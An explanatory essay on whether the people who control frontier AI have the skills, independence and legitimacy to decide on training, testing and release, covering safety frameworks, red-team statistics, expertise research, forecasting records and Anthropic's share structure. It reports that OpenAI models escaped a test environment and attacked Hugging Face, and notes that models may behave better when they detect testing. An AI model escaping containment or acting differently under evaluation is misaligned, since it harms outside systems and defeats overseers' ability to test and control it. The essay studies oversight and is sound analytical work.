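# Do the people who control AI development have the right skills?

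## What does it mean to ask whether the right people control AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train these systems are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At each company, a few people decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Critics who say the wrong people hold that power may mean that those people don't understand the technology, that they stand to gain too much from it, or that nobody gave them the right to decide for everyone else.

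"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers measure the computation used in training instead. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used to refine it after the original training run. This threshold is only a stand-in for ability and will become outdated. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must reconsider the definition every year.

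The number of companies that build AI depends on which models are counted. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for the finding that industry, rather than universities or governments, produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, warns that decisions in a handful of boardrooms could shape AI across the world. However, the OECD counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Many companies therefore build AI, but it is roughly true that only a few build frontier models, which can each cost more than most of those 47 developers could raise.

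### The decisions behind a model

Developing a model begins with a choice of research direction. Someone has to decide whether to assign people to larger models, models that can act for hours without help, or alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Ordinary researchers have some influence over this choice. *Researchers united*, from the American think tank Brookings, argues that making anything new takes many people, so a few committed employees can influence what a company develops.

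They have much less influence over the computing budget. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and, as Brookings notes, the companies' leaders control that money. The budget is also a safety decision, because monitoring models uses computing that could go to other work, and somebody has to approve that. When OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its models in August 2026, the extra computing came to about 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

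Next, a program trains the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. It does this first on a huge body of data and then in a series of refinements called post-training. A growing share of the improvement now comes from these refinements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

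OpenAI now holds, at least on paper, that important decisions about a model arise during training, not only at the end. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. If OpenAI is right, someone needs the power to stop a model's training before any customer has seen the model.

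OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) shows that even safety testing, which sounds like the most objective part of the process, relies partly on judgment. Before release, OpenAI runs tests whose scores serve as proxies for dangerous abilities, which it sorts into tiers. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic relevant training who wants to make a known threat, and the top tier if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but none proves by itself that it has. Staff therefore consider other evidence too, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour, and make what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment". The company treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because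 users may later find ways to get more out of it.

People have to interpret test results and decide what to do about them, including whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. OpenAI says it does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it writes down why it considers the risk acceptable. Tests can inform that judgment, but someone must still weigh a small chance of serious harm against benefits to a great many users, and no single science teaches how to do that.

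Incidents are the last link, and they affect the earlier ones. California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes injury or death. Within those limits, the company has to work out what happened, contain it and decide whether to change its plans.

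In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At about the same time, early tests suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have hacking abilities at the level OpenAI calls "Critical". OpenAI gave both developments as evidence of growing risk in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and it slowed work on Astra in early August. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the "Critical" threshold, which meant that, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That rating required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had not said who decided to slow down, according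 to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, published that August.

### The people and the rules

AI companies have much the same leadership roles, but the powers attached to them vary. A founder may have a great deal of power or none, depending on their shares and position. The chief executive runs the company from day to day and normally answers to the board of directors, which approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive. A trustee holds power for a stated purpose rather than for personal gain. Anthropic has trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

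The safety team sits below them and consists of the staff who test for dangerous abilities and design safeguards. Several teams may share this work. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had divided it by subject, with one owner for biological risk and another for cyber, so that no one group saw all of it; OpenAI disputes the report. An outside evaluator is an organization, not owned by the developer, that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside evaluators.

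Finally, a regulator is a public body with legal power over the company. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the Attorney General can seek penalties, but the 2025 law doesn't let either of them veto a release.

Most of these people work within a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The early frameworks were voluntary. California now requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish one and comply with it, though each company still writes its own rules and can change them.

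Some also work for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. Anthropic's founders chose this form in 2021, and OpenAI's for-profit arm adopted it in October 2025. This form lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't specify when they should or require them to know anything about AI.

### Four questions that people run together

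"Do the right people control AI?" contains at least four questions. The first is who has decision authority, meaning the recognised power to settle a matter, whether by vote, office, ownership or law. This is a question about documents and shareholdings, although the slowing of Astra shows that outsiders can't always answer it. The second is what skills each decision needs, which depends on the task and not on who holds the post. The third is whether the people with authority have those skills, which is a matter of their training and record. The fourth is whether a better match between skill and authority would lead to better results, which can't be determined from anyone's CV.

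Suppose a virologist on a company's safety team has tested a new model and believes it would give real help to an amateur trying to grow a dangerous virus. She knows which of her tests are solid and which might mislead, but she has no vote. A director who does have one spent his career in banking and cannot tell from her report whether the tests are any good. Authority and the relevant skill are poorly matched in this case.

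Giving the virologist a vote might be better, but not necessarily. The banker may ask sensible questions, see that she is competent and delay the release on her advice, in which case the mismatch does no harm. If the virologist had a vote, she might overrate the dangers of her own field and miss a weakness in the model's cyber safeguards that another specialist would have spotted.

AI companies deliberately separate the experts who advise from the managers who decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes expert recommendations about safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns staff specialists to draft periodic risk reports. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the safety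 framework, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. This division is normal, but the managers' ability to tell good advice from bad matters, as does whether they have to listen to it.

Competition further weakens the link between skill and results. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its framework to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the February 2026 version, it no longer commits to meeting such a standard regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If that is correct, a brilliant chief executive and a mediocre one facing the same rivals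 might well release much the same model at about the same time.

This argument is also very convenient for a company that wants to continue. Anthropic seems aware of this. When a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and trustees must explicitly approve the risk report, whereas normally they only receive it afterwards. New people may not change much either. Brookings observes that some employees have resigned after finding they could not affect their company's direction, and expects others to take their place, often with similar ideas.

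### Skill, interest and legitimacy

People can decide badly because they lack skill. They can also understand the matter perfectly and still decide badly because of a conflict of interest, meaning a personal or financial stake in one answer. Even people who are able and honest can lack legitimacy, meaning that the people affected have no reason to accept their right to decide.

Lack of skill, conflicts of interest and lack of legitimacy need largely different remedies. A company that lacks skill can train people, hire others, take advice or give the decision to people who know more. These steps don't remove a conflict of interest, and they may make it worse, because a well-informed person with a stake is better at finding reasons for what they already want. The remedy for a conflict is to disclose the stake, remove it, or give the decision to someone who has none. Legitimacy has to come from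 outside the company, through legislation, elections, courts or some other procedure that involves the public.

Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports treat skill and interest separately. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and, in particular, must know how such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, which counts against any team whose revenue depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. Neither reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, a requirement that an excellent evaluator could easily fail. OpenAI's arrangements for its four assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But each company chooses its own outsiders, although Anthropic needs its trustees' approval, so these rules do little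 for legitimacy.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) replies, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." This objection would be just as strong if Altman were the best-qualified person alive. Austin also argues that money and politics push companies and officials alike towards speed, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The poll is evidence of what people want, not of whether the executives are competent.

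Austin cites the Standards Authority for Frontier AI as a remedy that doesn't address the problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting it up in October 2026 to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. It is modeled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin argues that the brokers' body works because a government agency oversees it, and that the AI version has no such agency. Even if the companies staffed the authority with the best evaluators in the world, both of Austin's complaints would remain.

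Governments have the opposite problem. An elected legislature has a much better claim to decide than a chief executive does, but it may have no one who can understand a test report. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release, which takes skill as much as authority. Governments and companies also haven't agreed on who is in charge. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* later concluded that whether firms or the state should govern AI was still an open question.

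In practice the categories overlap. *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026) reports that Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, warned at a Harvard panel against letting only a fixed list of, say, 20 organisations evaluate models. His reason had more to do with knowledge than with rights, because members of the public might report faults that no expert had thought to look for. Similarly, the teacher in Daly's article who has to decide whether an AI tool belongs in the classroom has a claim to be heard because the decision affects her and her pupils. She may also know things about that classroom that the tool's makers don't.

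## What skills do decisions about frontier AI need?

Planning a training run requires different skills from reporting an accident. Expertise in machine learning, which means building systems that learn from data, matters at nearly every step in developing a model, but every step also requires other skills.

| Decision | What someone has to work out | Main skills |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Which work is likely to succeed, and what it could lead to | Machine learning, economics, ethics |
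| Computing budget | How much to spend on training, monitoring and safety research | Economics, machine learning, risk analysis |
| Training | Whether a run is going as planned, and when to stop it | Machine learning, security |
| Safety testing | What the model can do, and how far to trust the results | Statistics, security, machine learning, knowledge of the hazard (virology, for example) |
| Release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for whom | Risk analysis, law, economics, ethics |
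| Incident | What went wrong, how to contain it and whom to tell | Security, law, management |

Setting the computing budget requires economics, because someone has to estimate what each use of the computers is worth. Risk analysis estimates how likely various harms are and how bad they would be. Management matters most when there is bad news to report, since a tester who expects trouble for delaying a launch may soften her report. Training in ethics helps people notice who bears a risk and whether their own reasoning is consistent, but an ethicist can't look up the right answer the way a lawyer can look up a reporting deadline.

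Hardly anyone is good at all of these skills, so the people who decide always depend on others. A particular case makes it easier to see how much the decision-makers need to understand on their own.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company is about to release a model to the public. Its testers have tried 300 times to get the model to help them break into someone else's computer, and failed every time. A director who reads "0 out of 300" might conclude that the model doesn't help with hacking.

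Part of her problem is statistical. If the model misbehaved in 1 per cent of uses, each test would have a 99 per cent chance of coming out clean, and the chance of 300 clean tests in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A rate much above 1 per cent would very probably have shown up. Statisticians therefore call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same bound, a shortcut called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the exact number of clean tests needed for a 1 per cent bound at 299.

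If people use the model a million times a day, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 10,000 dangerous responses a day, and the tests can't rule that out. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies uses by failure rate as a first approximation, which doesn't account for users who adapt or attack.

The figure of 10,000 is an upper bound, and the true number might be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard method always gives a lower bound of zero when testers see no harmful outputs. Reducing the upper bound to ten cases a day would take about 300,000 tests with no harmful outputs, and reducing it to one would take about three million.

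Even these sums hold only if the tests are independent, but testers often write a few templates and vary the wording. If the 300 prompts came from 12 templates with 25 versions of each, and results within a template were mildly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), they would be equivalent to only about 88 independent tests under Kaur's correction. The ceiling would then rise to roughly 34,000 cases a day.

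Published results can hide this sort of problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of harmful responses among them. The people deciding on a release needed that number, because users receive responses. A director doesn't need to be able to do these calculations, but she should be able to ask whether a figure counts prompts or responses.

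She should also ask whether the tests resemble real use, which she can't settle with formulas. Kaur compared two public collections of test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some difference is to be expected, because the collections are meant to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, so someone who understands attackers has to judge how realistic the test prompts are.

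Attackers try many prompts, share the ones that work and reuse them, so prompts that exploit a weakness almost never seen in testing could make up most of what they send. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that even tests that perfectly resembled real use could miss failures, because the public will use the model many more times than its testers do.

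A skilled team of attackers can provide as much evidence about a model's safety as thousands of standard prompts. If a team would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and only 10 per cent of safe ones, its failure improves the odds that a model is safe by a factor of nine. If a second team would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, its failure improves the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and even five independent failures would improve them less than one failure by the first team. A company can measure a team's success rate against unsafe models by having the team attack a model known to be dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

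Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, which is a value judgement. Suppose the director thinks the model is equally likely to misbehave in 1 per cent of uses, which she considers unacceptable, or in 0.5 per cent, which she considers acceptable. By Kaur's formula, 300 clean tests shift the odds to about 4.5 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If she thinks releasing an unacceptable model is three times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, she should release the model. A colleague who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should refuse and ask for 915 clean tests.

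The two directors may agree on every fact, but they disagree about how to weigh harm to strangers against lost revenue and delayed benefits to users. Calling a rate "acceptable" is also a choice, since 0.5 per cent of a million is 5,000 cases a day, which might be tolerable for rude replies but hardly for break-ins. Knowing more statistics wouldn't settle any of this, and whether experts have a special claim to settle it is a question of legitimacy.

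### Doing the work and judging it

The director ran none of the tests, but she had to know what to ask the people who did. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, call these two abilities contributory and interactional expertise. The first is enough skill to do a field's work, and the second is enough understanding to discuss and question that work without being able to do it. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that a person can learn a field's language without doing its work, and can then understand the work well enough to make technical judgments as good as a practitioner's.

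Their best example is Collins himself. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish reasoned that a 40-metre prototype had already got its noise down to the necessary level, so the full-sized machine only had to be longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used the same configuration as the big detectors would. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, though he thought this would mean hard work rather than a fundamental obstacle. After nearly a decade in the field, Collins also passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a question-and-answer test, although the rules banned mathematical questions.

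A director could ask a safety team whether it tested the version the company is about to release, with the same tools attached. Collins and Evans describe interactional expertise as a principal resource for managers of technical projects. A director of a frontier developer needs this expertise, at least in testing and security, but doesn't need to be able to train a model.

According to Collins and Evans, interactional expertise takes long immersion in specialists' conversation. Clear explanations for outsiders can make people feel they understand a subject when they don't. One of Collins and Evans's tests is whether a person knows, without being told, which publications the specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Gravitational-wave physicists ignored it, but an outsider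 who found it in a journal could not have known that. The equivalent in AI might be knowing which safety benchmarks testers no longer trust.

Caring a great deal about a question is no substitute for being able to judge the evidence. Collins and Evans give the example of parents who believed that a vaccine had caused their children's autism. The parents had a large stake in the question and had thought about it constantly, but they couldn't tell a sound paper from an unsound one.

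A part-time director is unlikely to gain this kind of understanding from board papers. Collins and Evans also suspect that it fades without regular contact with practitioners, which is a serious problem in a field that changes from month to month. A chief executive who talks to engineers every day is much more likely to gain and keep it.

There are limits to what it entitles anyone to do. Collins thought he had argued quite well with Barish, but accepted that the decision was Barish's because Barish had to answer for it. He gave outsiders a larger role where the public is at risk, and imagined a case in which gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, caused cancer. Collins and Evans hold that physicists in such a case shouldn't change their minds about whether they had detected the waves, but might tell the people in charge that doubts too small to matter for physics were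 large enough to justify caution. Likewise, the severity of the harm doesn't change the 1 per cent upper bound in the release decision, but it does affect whether 1 per cent is good enough.

Some AI researchers would make excellent board members, but hands-on skill goes out of date. Collins and Evans mention distinguished scientists whose outdated expertise contributed to South Africa's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women. Skill also doesn't transfer automatically between specialties. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes how astrophysicists who moved into gravitational-wave research brought their old knowledge, but had to learn the new field's language to fit in. A board member from aviation or nuclear safety would be in a similar position, as would many machine learning researchers who had never worked on AI safety.

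Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

Survey respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two camps. Those in the "controllable tool" camp saw future AI systems as tools without their own goals, believed humans could always switch them off, and thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" camp expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of all respondents, 35 per cent agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 51 per cent expected self-preservation drives to emerge. Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical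 researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58 per cent knew at most the name. Even for the alignment problem, the figure was a third. The safety researchers, in turn, were less familiar than their colleagues with some standard machine learning concepts.

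Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism about AI risk. Among respondents who were familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry could explain their familiarity. Field also had respondents read a short passage, which in most cases warned about AI or other new technology, and their opinions hardly changed. The 51 per cent who expected self-preservation drives also suggest that people can grasp an idea without knowing its name.

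The survey had a response rate of about 10 per cent and included only about ten safety researchers, so it is too small and too self-selected for detailed comparisons between groups. It does support the more modest conclusion that a person can publish in machine learning and still not know the terms needed to question a safety team.

### When to trust experience

A chief executive with twenty years in technology may feel she can sense when a product is ready. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when such intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

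They concluded that two conditions have to hold. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, because burning buildings give signs before they collapse and commanders soon find out whether they read those signs correctly. Long-term political forecasters meet neither, and in a study that ran for many years they did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that skill in making decisions develops only under certain conditions.

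Several jobs at an AI company meet these conditions fairly well. An engineer who adjusts a training run can often see within hours or days whether the model is improving. A security tester knows almost immediately whether an attack has worked, and a product manager soon hears from customers if the model refuses harmless requests. People who have done these jobs for years have probably developed real intuition, though new methods will make some of it obsolete.

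Experience is a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose the chief executive has approved ten releases and none has led to disaster. By the same calculation as for the 300 tests, her record can't rule out a 26 per cent chance of disaster at each release. She probably feels much safer than that. Each model could also do more than the last, so the earlier releases may be weak evidence about the next one.

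The feedback can also be hard to interpret. If a company adds safeguards and nothing bad happens, nobody can be sure whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never there. Near misses help, and OpenAI presumably learned a lot about its defences when its models escaped from a test environment in 2026. But a few such events don't provide the long practice that Kahneman and Klein have in mind.

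Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals tend to be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, can be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An executive who bet years ago that larger models would work better has had plenty of feedback on that bet, but almost none on his judgment of how a terrorist might use those models. He may feel equally confident in both judgments, but Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

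Even people with the right training can't safely rely on intuition. In 1969, Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky asked experienced statisticians, two of them textbook authors, how many cases various experiments needed. When the statisticians answered by intuition, they failed to apply rules they knew. A director who feels that 300 tests must be plenty may be making the same mistake, so the company should calculate how many it needs.

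Kahneman and Klein recommend that algorithms replace loan officers, because few loans default and people are bad at picking out the ones that will. But such an algorithm needs many similar past cases, and there haven't been many AI catastrophes. For big decisions, they suggest Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Then each person reads out a reason, starting with the leader. This is meant to bring out doubts that people tend to keep to themselves once an organisation has committed to a plan. A premortem might work well before a release, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the room has.

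### How well have experts foreseen AI?

Forecasts of AI progress are a partial test of who understands the technology. They can often be checked within a year or two, whereas nobody can check a director's judgment of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd, a writer who was more bullish than most, also assessed his own forecasts.

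| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
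| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

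Todd attributes his own errors partly to uncertainty over whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He also misread the kind of curve that benchmark scores follow, which was a mistake about statistics more than about AI. On such a curve, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20 per cent, so a low score can rise sharply soon afterwards. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

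The scoring is informal, and Todd belongs to one of the panels he scores. Progress was also unusually fast over the eighteen months, which favors anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. Company leaders have the further advantage of seeing unreleased models and deciding how much to spend on the next ones. Their record suggests that they understand the pace of the technology better than most people do, but it is much weaker evidence that they can judge its dangers.

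Over shorter periods, forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, which tests hacking, an ability that people planning safeguards need to anticipate. The forecast there was 20 points too low.

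Specialist knowledge doesn't always make people better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks.

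People also tend to be too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. A board can't detect this overconfidence if it asks its experts only for a single number.

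Older surveys show that experts haven't always underestimated the speed of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews predictions that 352 AI researchers made about 32 milestones some years before ChatGPT, and judges them about right overall. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median answer was a 50% chance by 2040.

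A company may soon not need human experts for ordinary forecasting. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But deciding whether to release a model requires a conditional forecast, such as how much the chance of a serious cyberattack rises if the company releases it now instead of after three more months of testing. Alexander lists such forecasts among the problems AI forecasters have yet to master, so directors still have to rely on people for them.

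## Who has the final say over frontier AI systems?

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or a designated substitute normally decides whether to release a model, as Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei normally makes that decision together with the Responsible Scaling Officer. As of 2025, Google's framework had internal councils approve plans for handling dangerous abilities.

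Corporate charters are harder to change than safety frameworks, but they mostly cover who elects the directors. Kevin Frazier, director of a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen anything explicitly requiring Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on a release. If the chief executive wants to release a system, anyone who wants to stop it therefore usually has to overrule or replace them, which is much easier at some companies than at others.

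### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, sets out five classes of share. Anthropic has largely separated voting power from the amount invested, whereas most companies give more votes to people who put in more money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
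|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

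The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including who fills the three of the seven board seats that the trust doesn't control. Class F is an extreme case of a super-voting share, one whose portion of the votes far exceeds its portion of the company's value. There is only one Class F share, and it keeps 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. According to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

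A majority of Anthropic's seven founders directs the Class F share, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), so any four of them can settle a general vote. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would need the support of two other founders. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

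The founders' votes don't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million ordinary shares each and 5 per cent of the company at 847 million shares, so the seven together owned roughly a tenth of it. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of that, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company but still a majority of the general vote.

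This control can end. A founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares can lose their place in the group, and the Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of its seven members for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. Companies once used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one year.

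Going public strengthened the founders' position. Until then, investors who held preferred shares had their own board seat, as loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills that seat.

Investors haven't necessarily lost out. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But good shareholder returns don't show whether founders with secure votes take more care over dangerous products.

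Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped" to look after its mission. It has restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and chosen not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. Both decisions probably cost it revenue. But Anthropic made them before the Class F share existed, so although they are evidence about the founders' priorities, they don't show the effect of giving the founders a guaranteed majority.

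### The trust and its limits

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors and can remove them. Because the board chooses and oversees the chief executive, four directors voting together could block a release or dismiss Amodei. The trustees can't do either directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy under the prospectus. They have a direct say over a release only when the decision depends heavily on what rivals are doing, in which case Anthropic's safety framework requires their approval.

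For part of 2026, the trust was entitled to a board majority but didn't have one. One of its four directors resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. The trust had chosen only three of the six remaining directors. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei, his sister and the investors' director could have outvoted the trust's three. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

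Even with all the seats filled, the trust's majority may be weaker than it looks. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus of November 2026, notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If that approval has to come from someone outside the trust, the trustees control only three of the seven seats on their own.

The trustees answer to hardly anyone. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board.

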